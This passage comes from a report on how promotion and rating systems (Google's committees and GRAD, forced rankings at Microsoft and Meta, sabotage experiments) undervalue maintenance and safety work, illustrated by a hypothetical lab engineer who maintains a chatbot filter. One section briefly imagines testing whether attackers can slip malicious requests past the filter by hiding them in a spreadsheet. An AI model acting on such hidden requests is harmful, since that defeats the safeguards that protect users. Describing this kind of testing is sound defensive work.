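These are correlations, and officials with little hope of promotion may have felt freer to spend on sewers. To check this, Wu and colleagues looked only at officials whose age, education and career gave them better than average prospects. The penalty remained for mayors, but for party secretaries it was no longer statistically significant at the usual level. The check can't rule out differences in ambition or political connections, which don't appear on a résumé.

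The incentives may also have been changing. Zheng, Kahn and Sun present evidence that both the central government and the public were pressing city leaders to reduce pollution. In 2011 the central government made environmental protection an explicit criterion for judging city officials. A large protest could already ruin an official's career, so even an ambitious mayor had a reason to keep pollution below the level that would start one. A lab manager who fears a public scandal may similarly fund safety work, but only about as much as is needed to avoid one.

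These results are hard to apply to engineers for several reasons. A mayor decides how to spend a city's money and stays about three years, while an engineer mostly decides how to spend her own time and may face a review every six months. She can also leave for another lab if she dislikes her current lab's priorities. Perhaps most importantly, anyone can measure air quality, so the officials' superiors could have chosen to reward clean air. Sewers and waste treatment were therefore more like glue work that doesn't count toward promotion than like a prevented catastrophe that nobody can observe.

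## Does Google's promotion system favour launches?

Google is more like a frontier lab than a Chinese city is, because its engineers submit a packet when they seek promotion, as Hanna does. Former employees say the process rewarded new projects and neglected maintenance. Most of their evidence comes from the system Google used until 2022, in which a committee of strangers decided promotions.

### Promotion by committee

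Henderson (2017), who had worked at Google for more than ten years and managed its text-to-speech engineers, describes the company's promotion system in *Software Engineering at Google*. Google divided its engineering staff into a few roles, such as software engineer and research scientist, each with its own sequence of levels. Software engineers could reach the highest level without managing anyone. The higher levels required leadership, but an engineer could show it by writing software that had a huge impact or that very many other engineers used.

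Engineers could nominate themselves for promotion, or their manager could nominate them. The candidate wrote a self-review, colleagues and the manager added their assessments, and a promotion committee decided. An appeals committee could review the decision. Henderson calls the process very careful and thinks promoting the right people is critical to keeping incentives right. He also admits that it is extremely difficult to show with numbers that any of Google's practices improved its results.

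Michael Lynch, a software developer who left Google on 1 February 2018 after four years, gives a less favourable account in *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* (2018). He writes that promotion committees consist of senior engineers and managers who have never heard of the candidate, and that the candidate's own manager has no vote. The committee spends a day on a handful of packets, each containing colleagues' recommendations, design documents and short essays on why the work deserves a promotion.

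Lynch liked this at first, because strangers would have no favourites. They also gave each case far more time than the five minutes Hanna could expect in her calibration meeting. But they knew almost nothing about the candidate beyond what was in the packet.

### The GRAD system

In May 2022 Google introduced a new review process, Googler Reviews and Development (GRAD). Krouse and Efrati's *Google Overhauls Performance Review System After Employee Criticism* reported that staff had complained about the old process and that the new one was meant to improve morale and save time. Google's description for job applicants covers the new timetable but not who decides promotions. RetailWire's *Google rethinks employee reviews and promotions process* (2022) reported that managers would mainly decide them, instead of a group of managers and peers.

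| | Before May 2022 | Under GRAD |
|---|---|---|
| Performance ratings | Twice a year | Once a year |
| Who assembles the packet | The candidate | The manager |
| Who decides | A committee of strangers | Mainly managers |
| Can engineers nominate themselves? | Yes | Yes |

Being able to nominate oneself probably helps candidates less than it used to. The careers-advice site Taro points out that a candidate now needs the manager's support, because the manager has to write the packet. It also says that a committee still discusses the packet, so the manager doesn't decide alone in the "manager-led" process. In March 2023 technical staff had only three days to nominate themselves, according to Tech Newsday's *Google warns of fewer promotions in 2023* (2023).

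Promotions also became scarcer. NDTV's *Fewer Google Employees To Get Promotion To Senior Roles This Year* quotes an email telling staff to expect fewer promotions to level 6 (typically people with about ten years' experience) and above, because Google was hiring more slowly. A few months earlier, Google had asked managers to class 6% of staff, or roughly 10,000 people, as low performers, up from 2% under the old system (Victor, *10,000 Google Employees Could Be Rated as Low Performers*).

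The 2025 changes concerned pay. *Google to Cut Bonuses for Underperforming Staff Under New Rewards Framework* (Jackson, 2025) explains that GRAD has five ratings, from "Not Enough Impact" to "Transformative Impact", and that each sets a multiplier for the employee's bonus and shares. HR Brew (2025) reported that an April memo let more staff receive a high rating and slightly reduced the bonus and shares of people with low ones. A good rating therefore became worth more, but it doesn't lead directly to promotion. Taro says that Google deliberately keeps ratings and promotion separate.

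In 2026 Google began to count the use of AI in some software engineers' reviews. Managers may consider it but don't have to, a Google spokeswoman said in the Wall Street Journal story *Tech firms aren’t just encouraging workers to use AI. They’re enforcing It* (Hindustan Times). Some managers have told staff in sales, strategy and operations to expect the same, and Google expects more fluency from senior people, according to Infobae's *Google hizo lo que ninguna empresa se animaba a decir* (2026). This needn't favour launches, since engineers can use AI to write tests for old systems as well as to build new ones, but it gives managers another measure that is easier to count than prevented failures.

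### Lynch's two refusals

For his first two years at Google, Lynch mainly looked after an old data pipeline, a chain of programs that processes data in stages. It was overloaded and often stopped without warning or produced wrong results. He fixed dozens of bugs, wrote tests to keep them from coming back, deleted thousands of lines of unnecessary code and documented how the system worked.

The few figures the pipeline recorded made it look as if he had done harm. The bug count rose because he was finding bugs, and the pipeline failed more often because he had made it stop when something looked wrong, rather than pass on bad data as before. Other developers spent far less time on repairs, but nobody measured that. He had also put his own projects aside for weeks or months to help a colleague whose launch was in danger, and he thought the committee would see this as evidence of the colleague's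 leadership and of his own unimportance.

The committee turned him down, saying that he hadn't proved he could handle technical complexity and that it couldn't see his impact on Google. Yet his latest performance rating had been "Strongly Exceeds Expectations". Like the engineer in Reilly's story about glue work, he was refused promotion on the basis of much the same work that had earned him good reviews.

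Lynch first decided to keep doing this work and record it better. His team was getting a lot of false alarms by email, and he planned to count them before fixing them so that his next packet could include a graph of the decline. Later he began asking, before starting any task, whether it would help his case for promotion, and if it wouldn't, he didn't do it. He avoided all maintenance, and fixed or even reported bugs only when they threatened his project's launch. He also stopped interviewing job candidates, which he had been doing once or twice a week.

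Lynch's account is direct evidence, though from one person, that a promotion process can change what an engineer does. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift towards work that the employer can measure. Lynch had cared about the pipeline for its own sake, which kept him working on it for about two years.

He applied for promotion again and received the highest performance rating, which about 5% of staff got in each cycle. The committee agreed that he had done senior-level work for the past six months, when he had been choosing tasks for how they would look in his promotion packet. But it wanted a longer record before promoting him, and he resigned.

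Lynch concludes that the committee didn't reward bug fixing or helping the team. He saw its decisions and the reasons it gave, but not its discussions. A simple preference for launches doesn't explain his second result well, because the committee praised his work even though management had cancelled the project six weeks before the period ended. Perhaps the committee wanted proof that the work was difficult and had an effect, which new projects usually provide more of than repairs do. If so, better records might have won him a promotion for the repairs. He never found out, because he changed both the kind of work he did and how he documented it.

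GRAD might have helped him, because under GRAD the manager writes the packet, and his manager already thought he was capable of senior-level work. A manager who has seen a pipeline fail every week doesn't need a graph to know the value of a working one. But a manager whose own next promotion depends on launches may not want a good engineer working on an old system.

### Polishing Google Sheets

Zach Lloyd led Google Sheets and later founded the software company Warp. In Warp's *The Google Incentive Mismatch*, he recalls that users asked for many small improvements that would bring Sheets closer to Microsoft Excel, such as the ability to select cells that weren't next to each other and to insert or delete a block of cells. His engineers cared about the product and wanted to make these changes, but they also wanted promotions, so the team put the changes off in favour of projects that would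 look better to a promotion committee.

Lloyd doesn't say when or how often this happened, but he led the team and took part in these choices. He describes a constant struggle over them, so his account is broader than Lynch's, which concerns one career. He also complains that projects had too many "leads", because leading something helped people reach the next level. Engineers wrote design documents after building a feature, purely to explain it to the committee.

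Lloyd then claims more broadly that managers create confusing products that compete with one another while existing ones languish, because launching something new is one of the best ways to get promoted. He is inferring other people's motives, and he names no product or manager. He also has some interest in the comparison, since he is advising start-ups on how to avoid Google's culture and his company competes for the same engineers.

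Lynch and Lloyd both wrote their accounts after leaving Google. Engineers who are happy with their promotions seldom publish essays about the process, so we can't tell from these accounts how common such experiences were.

### Launches and landings

Some of the best evidence comes from Barroso, an engineer and executive who stayed at Google. In a 2017 essay collected in *Short Essays on Engineering Culture*, he and a colleague argue that a launch is not a meaningful goal in itself. They warn that too much emphasis on launches encourages unripe products, spreads people's efforts too thinly and discourages continuous improvement.

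The essay proposes that Google celebrate and reward "landings" rather than launches. A landing happens when a piece of work achieves a measurable success, such as happier users or a more robust system. The names come from Apollo 11, whose landing on the moon was a far bigger accomplishment than its take-off.

Everyone can see a launch, but people have to agree on what counts as a landing. The essay suggests several measures, including how many people use a product every day, how many keep using it and how long the slowest requests take. The right one depends on the product, and the team should choose it early.

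A landing criterion for Lynch's pipeline might have been that engineers could diagnose a failure within four hours, instead of several days, and that this held for three months. The figures are invented, but a target like this would have let him show progress without a launch, which he couldn't offer because the pipeline had existed for years. The rise in recorded failures would also no longer have counted against him. For a new product, the criterion might be that a quarter of its first users are still using it after six months. A team that moved on immediately after the launch could not yet claim to have met it.

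Barroso and his colleague wanted credit for landings to cover work that improves or simplifies existing systems. Their examples include the teams that maintain Google's build system and the program that updates its Chrome browser. They also mention engineers who anticipate problems and simplify a solution while reviewing someone else's code. The only visible result of such a review may be that the colleague's software is smaller.

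The change would also make it easier to argue for a delay, which looks like lost time in a company that counts launches. Google Photos postponed its launch by six months to get the product right, and according to the essay, delaying a launch can make the landing come sooner.

Barroso had made a related complaint in 2014, when he wrote that Google glamorised "moonshots", its word for attempts to make something ten times better. He thought most of its success came from steady improvements of 1.3 to 2 times. A team that makes a system 1.3 times better every quarter will have made it about 10.6 times better after nine quarters, but reviewers who look at one half-year at a time will see an improvement of only 1.7 times.

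In 2022 he compared building a new system with improving an old one. In his example, a new system halves the time users wait, and half of them switch to it within three years. The average wait falls by 25%, but the company now needs two teams to maintain two systems. Applying the same idea to the old system cuts everyone's wait by 20%, which gives the company almost as much benefit without a second team. An engineer writing a promotion packet may still prefer the new system, because "I built a system that is twice as fast" is likely to impress strangers more than "I made the existing system 20% faster".

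It is unclear how far Google adopted the idea. Barroso kept using the word "landing". In a 2021 template for large technical decisions he asked for "objective metrics for landings", and in the 2022 essay he praised achievements that land without a launch. He evidently expected colleagues to understand him, but this doesn't show that promotion committees started counting landings. GRAD's ratings refer to impact, which sounds close to what Barroso wanted, but Lynch's first committee had also asked about impact and still couldn't see the value of his repairs.

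The 2017 essay shows that a senior insider with no obvious grudge thought, like Lloyd, that launches received too much attention when Google decided what to celebrate and reward. It doesn't discuss promotion committees or give any figures on who got promoted.

### Reliability engineers and required checks

Google also had a career path for people who keep its systems running. Henderson lists site reliability engineers as a separate role with its own levels. Candidates could have slightly weaker programming skills if they knew more about subjects such as computer networks. Google also encouraged other software engineers to spend six months working in reliability.

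Lynch was a software engineer, so the committee may have judged him for a different job from the one he was doing. A reliability engineer who had rescued the same pipeline might have had a better case for promotion. But a separate role doesn't guarantee equal treatment, and Henderson gives no figures on whether reliability engineers were promoted as often as comparable software engineers.

Google also used mandatory checks, not just promotion, to make engineers careful. At least one other engineer had to review every change to the main body of code. Teams had to test how their software handled heavy use before they released it, and new products went through a formal approval process. An engineer who cared only about promotion would still do this work, since the launch depended on it. Even at his most calculating, Lynch fixed the bugs that endangered his launch and dropped only the work that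 nothing forced him to do.

### Seshadri's complaint about caution

Praveen Seshadri thought Google was too cautious. He worked there as a software engineer from early 2020, when Google bought his company, AppSheet, until January 2023. *Google is mismanaged and has ‘delusions of exceptionalism’* (Taylor, 2023) reports on the blog post he published the next month. Seshadri described staff as mice in a maze of approvals, launch processes and performance reviews, and said that risk mitigation took priority over everything else. He thought promotions and bonuses discouraged people from challenging the status quo. Google didn't respond to questions about the post.

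If Seshadri is right, promotion at Google rewarded caution, which is hard to reconcile with Lloyd's claim that launching something new was one of the best ways to get promoted. They may have seen different parts of the company in different years. They could also both be right about the same team. If every launch needs a dozen approvals, launching anything is difficult, and a promotion committee may be more impressed by an engineer who manages it.

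Not all caution is safety work, because approvals can protect the signer's reputation or the company's revenue without making the product any safer for users. Seshadri said that Google's slowness didn't mean it was doing things right. He had run a start-up, and a process that looks excessive to a founder might still be too weak for a product with a billion users. His complaint is good evidence that Google didn't launch things recklessly, but much weaker evidence about whether engineers got credit for reducing risks.

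### Why Google abandons products

People who think promotion drives Google's choices often point to its chat products. The company launched Google Talk in 2005, Hangouts in 2013 and Allo in 2016, but later closed all three and moved users to Google Chat and other services. Programmers call the supposed cause "promotion-driven development". On this theory, people launch a product to get promoted, then leave for the next one because maintaining the first won't earn them another promotion.

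Weak demand explains at least some of the closures. When Allo appeared, WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger already had about a billion users each, and few people wanted another chat app. Weak demand doesn't explain why Google kept launching chat apps, but strategy might. A company that fears losing its users to a rival has reason to try again, and businesses and families have different enough needs to justify separate products for a while.

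Executives may also close products for reasons unrelated to the people who built them. Henderson says that Google had no well-defined process for approving or cancelling projects, and that after ten years he still didn't fully understand how it made these decisions. Executives sometimes cancelled a large project outright, or moved work from several offices into one. Lynch lost projects in this way. His manager attributed the reassignments to changes in strategy or staffing, and Google eventually gave all of his team's projects to a team in India. Losing the projects hurt his chances of promotion. He had wanted them to survive at least until he could launch them.

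Barroso suggests another reason for duplicate products. He says engineers are enthusiastic about building their own systems and so overlook how much work a new one needs in areas like reliability, security and privacy. They might do this even in a company without promotions.

Google's own records could help show which explanation is right. If promotion were the main cause, the people who launched a product would tend to leave it soon after being promoted, and even products with plenty of users would then decline. If demand were the main cause, products would close when usage was low, regardless of who had left. Without such records, the chat products are weak evidence about promotion. Lloyd's account of Sheets is better evidence because he took part in the decisions he describes.

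### From maintenance to safety

These witnesses write about repairs, small features and duplicate products. None of them worked on AI safety, and none says that Google's promotion process weakened it. Barroso comes closest to the subject when he praises engineers who anticipate problems. Applying their evidence to safety is therefore an inference, and it is stronger for some kinds of safety work than for others.

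The comparison works best for maintaining safeguards. Hanna's filter, like Lynch's pipeline, is an existing system that other people notice mainly when it fails. If she improves her monitoring, she will probably detect more successful attacks, and her figures will get worse, as his did. A committee of strangers or a manager from another team could easily read that as a decline.

The inference is weaker for tests that a lab must complete before it releases a model. If a failed test can stop the launch, people who want the launch have a reason to get the test done, though not necessarily to make it hard to pass. That incentive doesn't apply to checks that continue after the launch, when the product team has already shipped and the engineers may be thinking about their next promotion packet.

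Google judged its research scientists on their research contributions, including publications, so a safety researcher with good papers wouldn't have needed a launch. It's unclear whether any of this holds for safety staff at Google DeepMind, the company's frontier lab, because a general account of Google's engineers may not describe their reviews.

Landings would help with only part of the problem. Hanna can define one for the harmless requests her filter blocks by mistake and another for the common attacks it stops. She could easily write a criterion for preventing a rare catastrophe too, but she would have to wait centuries to show that she had met it.

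## What do forced rankings and calibration do to cooperative work?

Some companies use a forced distribution, or stack ranking, and decide in advance how many good ratings to give. Even a reviewer who understood Hanna's filter perfectly might then have to give her a low rating, because each engineer's good rating leaves one fewer for colleagues. Safety work often involves finding problems in colleagues' work, so it may suffer more than most work when those colleagues are competing for the same ratings.

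### Quotas, guidelines and calibration

People often confuse a forced distribution with two milder arrangements. Under a guideline distribution, the company tells managers what share of employees it expects at each rating but allows exceptions, as GitLab does. In calibration without a quota, managers only try to make ratings mean the same thing on every team.

| Arrangement | What the company sets | If all ten people on a team do well |
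|---|---|---|
| Forced distribution | The share of staff in each rating | Someone still gets a low rating |
| Guideline distribution | An expected share | Their manager has to argue for an exception |
| Calibration without a quota | A common standard | All ten can get high ratings |

A company can both hold calibration meetings and impose a quota, which is probably why people confuse the two. In a survey quoted by The Conference Board in 2013, 29% of companies used a forced curve and more than 90% used some kind of rating.

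A cap on high ratings is a partial quota. In September 2026 the US government's personnel office limited high ratings to 40% of federal employees and called the limit "a ceiling, not a target", according to Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026). A cap doesn't force anyone into the bottom rating. But if 60% of an office deserve a high rating, a third of them won't get one, just as they wouldn't under a quota.

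What managers do may also differ from the official description. *‘A rushed and complicated system’* (Heckman, 2026) reported that the federal limit had managers focusing on hitting the numbers and risked setting teammates against each other. *‘It’s The Price is Right’* (Wagner, 2026) reported a whistleblower's claim that the immigration agency USCIS imposed a forced distribution in 2025, months before the government lifted its ban on the practice.

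### How a quota reaches a small team

Suppose a division of 1,000 people must give its lowest rating to 10% of them. The head of the division asks each of ten departments for ten names, and each department asks each of its ten teams for one. This is the easiest way to divide the quota, since nobody has to compare people from different teams. But weak performers are unlikely to be spread so evenly.

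If the weakest 100 people are scattered at random, the chance that a team of ten has none of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that it has exactly one is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The other 26% or so of teams have two or more. A manager with no weak performers has to give the lowest rating to someone who doesn't deserve it, while a manager with two has to rate one of them too highly. Across the division, about 35 of the 100 lowest ratings would go to the wrong people, even if every manager judged their own team perfectly.

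The division could reduce these errors by applying the quota to larger groups. If each department ranked all 100 of its people together, only about 12% of the lowest ratings would go to the wrong people, again assuming perfect judgement. But the managers would have to rank many people they had never worked with, so their judgement would be much worse. A company that wants to avoid the errors that quotas cause in small teams therefore has to rely more on calibration, with managers comparing people they barely know.

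A small team hired for its strength fares worst under a per-team quota. Suppose a lab chooses ten security engineers so carefully that each has only a 2% chance of being among the division's weakest tenth. The chance that none of them is that weak is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so requiring one low rating per team would usually punish somebody who is doing well. If the team can also give only two top ratings but five of its members are in the best fifth of the division, three of them miss out. They could improve their ratings by moving to a weaker team, which a lab has little reason to encourage.

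### The case for forcing managers to choose

Companies adopted forced distributions because managers tend to give nearly everyone a good rating. Managers may dislike delivering bad news, want to seem like good leaders, or worry about underpaying someone by mistake. But if everyone gets the same rating, good work earns nothing extra. This could hurt Hanna too, because even a manager who knows how good her filter is can't reward her for it if the whole team is rated "exceeding". Jack Welch, the former chief executive of General Electric, promoted a "vitality curve" that required each manager to identify the top 20% and bottom 10% of their team every year.

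The economists Johannes Berger, Christine Harbring and Dirk Sliwka tested in a laboratory how forced rankings affect effort. Berger describes the experiment in detail in *Compensation, Performance and Selection* (2011), and the journal version appeared in 2013 as *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*. Each group had one supervisor and three workers of similar ability. In each round the workers spent two and a half minutes counting how often the number 7 appeared in blocks of random digits. They scored two points for a correct answer and lost half a point for a wrong one.

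After each round the supervisor saw everyone's score and rated each worker from 1 (best) to 5. A worker earned €10 for the best rating and nothing for the worst, while the supervisor earned 30 cents for every point the workers scored. Participants collected the money for only a few randomly drawn rounds. Some supervisors could rate as they liked, while others had to give one worker a 1 or 2, one a 3 and one a 4 or 5.

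Supervisors who could choose ratings freely were lenient. On a scale where lower is better, their average rating in the first eight rounds was 1.7, compared with 2.8 under the forced distribution. Their groups also scored about 5% lower than groups under the forced distribution, and this gap grew to 12% when the supervisor had to pay half of each bonus.

These gains came from distinguishing good work from bad, which doesn't always require a quota. Among supervisors who were free to choose their ratings, those who gave workers different ratings generally got more output in the next round than those who rated everyone the same.

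What people were used to also mattered. When groups moved from free ratings to a forced distribution halfway through, output rose by about five points at first and then fell two or three points below that of groups that kept free ratings. Workers had grown used to good ratings and could no longer get them. US federal employees are now going through a similar change. Heckman (2026) reports in *IRS says it needs top performers* that one division of the IRS, the tax agency, has warned staff who get lower ratings this year against "deliberately choosing mediocrity". The warning shows that managers fear a drop in effort, but not that one has happened.

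A company can also use forced rankings to decide whom to dismiss. Steve Scullen, a management professor at Drake University, and his co-authors simulated companies that fired a fixed percentage of their lowest-rated staff every year for 30 years. They varied the percentage fired, the reliability of the ratings, how well the companies hired and how many people quit. According to Newswise, the average potential of the workforce improved in every scenario, by as much as 48% when ratings were reliable and companies fired the most people.

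But the workforce's yearly improvement fell quickly, from about 16% in each of the first two years to 2% in the sixth and 1% in the tenth, and it stopped after the twentieth. This makes sense because once the weakest people have gone, those at the bottom are hardly worse than their likely replacements. A later simulation, *A new hope for rank and yank*, suggests that a probation period before dismissal could keep some of the gains and seem fairer to staff.

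The simulated employees in Scullen's model had no reason to help or obstruct one another. The model measured people's potential and, as Scullen pointed out, left out side effects on morale and productivity. It is therefore decent evidence that firing the lowest-rated staff can improve a workforce for a few years, but it isn't evidence of how the remaining staff will treat each other.

Research managers disagree about forced distributions. In IRI's *Can a forced to a normal distribution annual review system work?*, one research director blames poor reward systems partly on managers' fear of dismissing mediocre employees. Another contributor says that in small or high-performing teams, forced distributions damage the informal collaboration that innovation needs.

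### Rivals who can do each other harm

In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, the economist Edward Lazear (1989) argued that when pay depends on how people compare with their colleagues, they can get ahead by doing better work or by making their colleagues' work worse. A bigger pay gap between winners and losers encourages both, so he concluded that employers who compare people should make their pay somewhat more equal than they otherwise would.

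The incentive can discourage people from helping each other without anyone behaving badly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a top rating is worth $20,000 more to Hanna than an ordinary one, and an hour of her own work raises her chance of getting it by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $40. If she spends the hour improving a rival's launch instead, she gives up that $40 and makes the rival look better, which lowers her chance by, say, another 0.1 points and costs her $20. An hour of help therefore costs her $60, or $30 if the gap in pay is only $10,000.

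Without a quota, the rival's success wouldn't hurt Hanna, and the hour would cost her $40. So an ordinary review can discourage help by giving her more credit for her own goals than for helping, and a forced distribution makes this worse. The extra cost should be largest in a small team, where one colleague's success makes a big difference to her chances. In a comparison group of 100, helping one person would hardly affect them.

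Berger and his colleagues tested the more hostile version of this theory in a further experiment. Workers could block a colleague's screen for 20 seconds by giving up three seconds on their own, and the victim didn't know who had done it. The table shows average group scores over the first eight rounds.

| Setting | Free ratings | Forced distribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage possible | 64.1 | 67.3 | +5% |
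| No sabotage possible, supervisor pays half of each bonus | 59.9 | 67.2 | +12% |
| Sabotage possible | 48.5 | 34.2 | −30% |

Workers rated on a forced distribution sabotaged each other about eight times per group in every round, twice as often as workers rated without one. The damage grew over time. Across all sixteen rounds, the forced groups averaged 33.3 points, 18 fewer than the other groups. Each arm of the sabotage experiment had only 16 groups, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

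Some sabotage also occurred under free ratings, and it tended to increase after a supervisor chose to vary ratings more. So the harm seems to come from competition for unequal rewards in general, which a quota makes unavoidable.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to a real office. Berger stresses that sabotage in the experiment was anonymous and unusually easy. The participants were also strangers doing a dull task, whereas engineers who sabotage a colleague may have to work with that person for years.

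There is little other evidence. Loberg, Nueesch and Foege (2021) knew of no other study that compared a forced distribution with differences supervisors chose freely. After a field study, Pull and Glökler (2020) warned companies that forced distributions might make employees less cooperative.

### Microsoft drops the curve

Microsoft is the best-known company to have tried stack ranking and given it up. Two of its pay executives described the system in a 2012 talk reported by SHRM. From 2011, each employee received a single rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on their manager's assessment and a calibration process, typically among managers one or two levels above the employee. A "targeted distribution" limited the share of staff in each rating. Managers judged each employee's results partly against those of peers. The rating determined the employee's raise, bonus and stock award, and anyone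 rated 5 got none of these. The executives said that employees had become more satisfied with their pay.

The journalist Kurt Eichenwald heard a very different account. In a 2012 *Vanity Fair* article quoted by BGR, he wrote that every current and former Microsoft employee he interviewed had called stack ranking the company's most destructive process. People on a team of ten knew from the first day that only two would get a great review, however good they all were. According to BGR, executives also told him that many of the best developers did everything they could to avoid working with other top developers. We would expect this when top ratings are limited, because each strong colleague lowers a developer's chance of getting one.

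Stephen Toulouse, who had left Microsoft that year after 18 years there, agreed with the article and told GeekWire that the system needed to go. He found it demoralising that someone could work 80-hour weeks, exceed every goal and still lose out because somebody else in the peer group had done the same.

Eichenwald's interviews are strong evidence that many people at Microsoft hated stack ranking, but weaker evidence that it caused the company's decline, because he chose whom to interview and Microsoft also made many bad product decisions.

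Microsoft abolished its forced ranking system in November 2013. Lisa Brummel, its head of human resources, told staff in an email that there would be "no more curve" and "no more ratings". Reviews would consider what people did themselves, how they used ideas from others and what they contributed to others' success. Managers applauded when Brummel announced the change. She told GeekWire that a forced distribution "wasn't getting at the teamwork principles" behind the company's recent reorganisation.

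Her explanation carries some weight, because she had run the old system and had access to the company's records. But she didn't publish any figures on cooperation before and after the change. She also defended the old system as suited to an earlier period, when Microsoft focused on individual performance.

Some competition remained because managers still had to stay within a pay budget, so a bigger bonus for one person could mean a smaller one for another. But a manager with ten good engineers could now pay them about the same and didn't have to declare one of them a failure.

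### Large technology companies in 2025 and 2026

Since then, large technology companies have moved towards bigger differences in pay, though not necessarily fixed quotas. Meta's new review programme, Checkpoint, applies to work done in 2026. According to Storyboard18's *Meta overhauls performance reviews with 300% bonus push for top talent*, the programme has four ratings and a separate award for a very small group.

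| Result at Meta | Bonus multiplier |
|---|---|
| Meta Award | 300% |
| Outstanding | 200% |
| Excellent | 115% |
| Needs Improvement | 50% |
| Not meeting expectations | 0% |

Storyboard18 describes these as percentages of base salary. Exame's *Com foco em resultados, Meta aposta em bônus de até 300%* (2026) calls them multipliers of a base bonus in one place and percentages of salary in another. They are almost certainly multipliers of a target bonus, because Meta expects to rate most people "Excellent", and if the figures were percentages of salary, most of its staff would get a bonus larger than their salary.

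An expectation that most people will be rated "Excellent" is a guideline, not a quota. But Meta also cut about 5% of its staff as low performers in early 2025. When a company decides in advance how many low performers to dismiss, managers have to find that many, which has much the same effect as a quota for low ratings.

Meta will review staff twice a year and pay bonuses after each review, according to The Hans India's *Meta Plans Biannual Performance Reviews as Bonuses Continue Amid New Layoffs*. It also wants reviews to take less time. Employees were spending about 330,000 hours a year on feedback about their colleagues, and fewer than a quarter of managers found it particularly useful. Cutting that feedback would save time, but it may be the only evidence that someone has been quietly fixing other people's problems.

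Microsoft has not announced a return to the curve, but by 2025 it scored employees' rewards on a scale from 0 to 200. Windows Central's *Improve or leave* (2025) reported that people who scored 60 or less could not transfer to another team, and that Microsoft would not rehire them for two years if they left. In 2026 Microsoft changed its reviews again to distinguish much more sharply between employees, according to Mint's *LinkedIn overhauls employee bonuses*.

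Late in 2026, Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, announced extra stock for its highest-rated staff and formal talks with managers for those who fall below expectations. Mint's *Microsoft overhauls Azure compensation model* quotes the division's head as saying that pay for performance works only if the company is "equally rigorous on both sides". Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'* reports that his memo also asks for "a meaningful step-change in impact". An engineer who keeps a system as safe as it was last year would have trouble showing a step-change.

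LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, bases half of each annual bonus on the company's results and half on the individual's. From its 2027 financial year, only individual performance will count. An engineer who helps another team would barely affect LinkedIn's overall results, so the current formula can't reward that help much. But it does give everyone a shared interest in those results, which the new formula will remove.

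Google's 2025 changes to bonuses also widened pay differences. The company had earlier asked managers to class 6% of staff as low performers, which could work like a guideline or a quota, depending on how strictly the company enforced it.

Amazon had its own version of stack ranking in 2013, according to *Microsoft does away with stack ranking* (l33tdawg, 2013). In 2021 *The Seattle Times* reported on internal Amazon documents that set a goal of losing about 6% of office staff each year. Both reports are too old to establish what Amazon does in 2026.

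### Checking a rival's launch

Suppose Hanna's colleague Ben, who is in her comparison group, is about to launch a feature that lets the chatbot read spreadsheets. Hanna could spend ten hours testing whether an attacker can get malicious requests past her filter by hiding them in a spreadsheet. At $60 an hour, the check would cost her $600 in expected pay, including $200 lost because it would improve Ben's launch.

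The sabotage experiment supports one part of this argument, that people who compete for ratings will harm each other's results when doing so is easy and anonymous. It didn't test whether they also stop helping each other, and its participants weren't looking for safety flaws. Skipping a voluntary check is even easier than blocking a screen, and Ben would never know that Hanna had thought of doing one. So neglect might be more common than sabotage in a lab, but this is an inference.

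If Hanna's check finds a serious flaw and her report delays Ben's launch past the end of the review period, her own chances improve. Competition could therefore encourage people to report flaws in their rivals' work, including trivial ones, and managers might come to distrust the serious reports as well. But Hanna also has reasons to keep quiet. Ben may write her peer feedback, and his manager may sit in her calibration meeting. No study described here tests which of these effects is stronger.

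Ranking Hanna only against other safety staff would remove her rivalry with Ben, but it would turn the people who know most about her work into her competitors. If she discovered a new way to get past a filter, she would have a reason to fix her own filter before telling them. Again, this is only reasoning, and people who joined a lab because they worry about AI might well share the discovery at once.

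Mandatory checks avoid part of the problem because Hanna can't refuse to do them, but she can still do them badly. A reviewer who approves a change after ten minutes leaves the same signature as one who spent a day trying to break it.

Calibration causes a separate problem, even without a quota. Hanna's manager can't explain her check as quickly as Ben's manager can explain a feature with 200,000 users. Larson and critter.blog both suggest from experience that work that is easier to explain will be rated higher, but neither measured whether simple achievements get higher ratings than equally valuable complicated ones.

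A calibration meeting could also help Hanna, because it brings together managers from different teams. Ben's manager may be the only other person in the room who knows that her check saved the launch. He can say so with only a little embarrassment about the flaw if there is no quota, but under a quota, speaking up might give Hanna a top rating that he wanted for Ben.

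## How has security engineering dealt with the same problem?

Security engineers had the same trouble with reviews as Hanna long before chatbots existed. When they do their job well, nothing goes wrong. Their checks can also delay launches. Attackers respond to every new defence by trying something else, so an engineer may work hard all year just to keep a system as safe as it was.

In other ways, security is much easier to judge than the prevention of an AI catastrophe. Attacks happen all the time. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports an estimate that the public catalogue of software flaws will grow by a record 72,000 entries this year. An engineer can prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it. Large breaches tend to become public, and a company that neglected security may have to explain itself to its customers or Congress. If performance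 reviews undervalue security work under these conditions, they probably undervalue work against rarer harms even more.

Microsoft is a particularly useful case because journalists and government investigators both examined its failures, and the company then changed its performance reviews.

### Andrew Harris and the login flaw

Andrew Harris joined Microsoft in 2014, in a team that responded to attacks on the company's most sensitive customers. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2024 that he began studying a puzzling break-in at a large technology company in 2016. Months later he found a flaw in a Microsoft product that people used to log in once for nearly all their work programs.

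The product used a secret key to sign digital tokens, which proved to other programs who the user was. An attacker who had broken into a customer's own server could steal the key, forge tokens and log in to the customer's cloud accounts as any user, including the one with the most access. The forged tokens looked genuine, so the attacker left almost no trace. Harris later learned that the forged tokens also bypassed extra login steps, such as codes sent by text message.

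Harris took the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that decides which reported flaws the company needs to fix. Its staff declined to act because an attacker would first have to get into the customer's server, which they regarded as the "security boundary". Harris then asked the product team to tell customers to turn off the single login until Microsoft had a lasting solution. By his account, a product manager agreed that the flaw was serious but rejected the idea because a public warning might help attackers and logging in twice would annoy customers. Harris said the manager also objected that Microsoft would lose an advantage over a rival, Okta, and that the change would cause trouble for federal employees just when Microsoft was hoping for a share of a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract.

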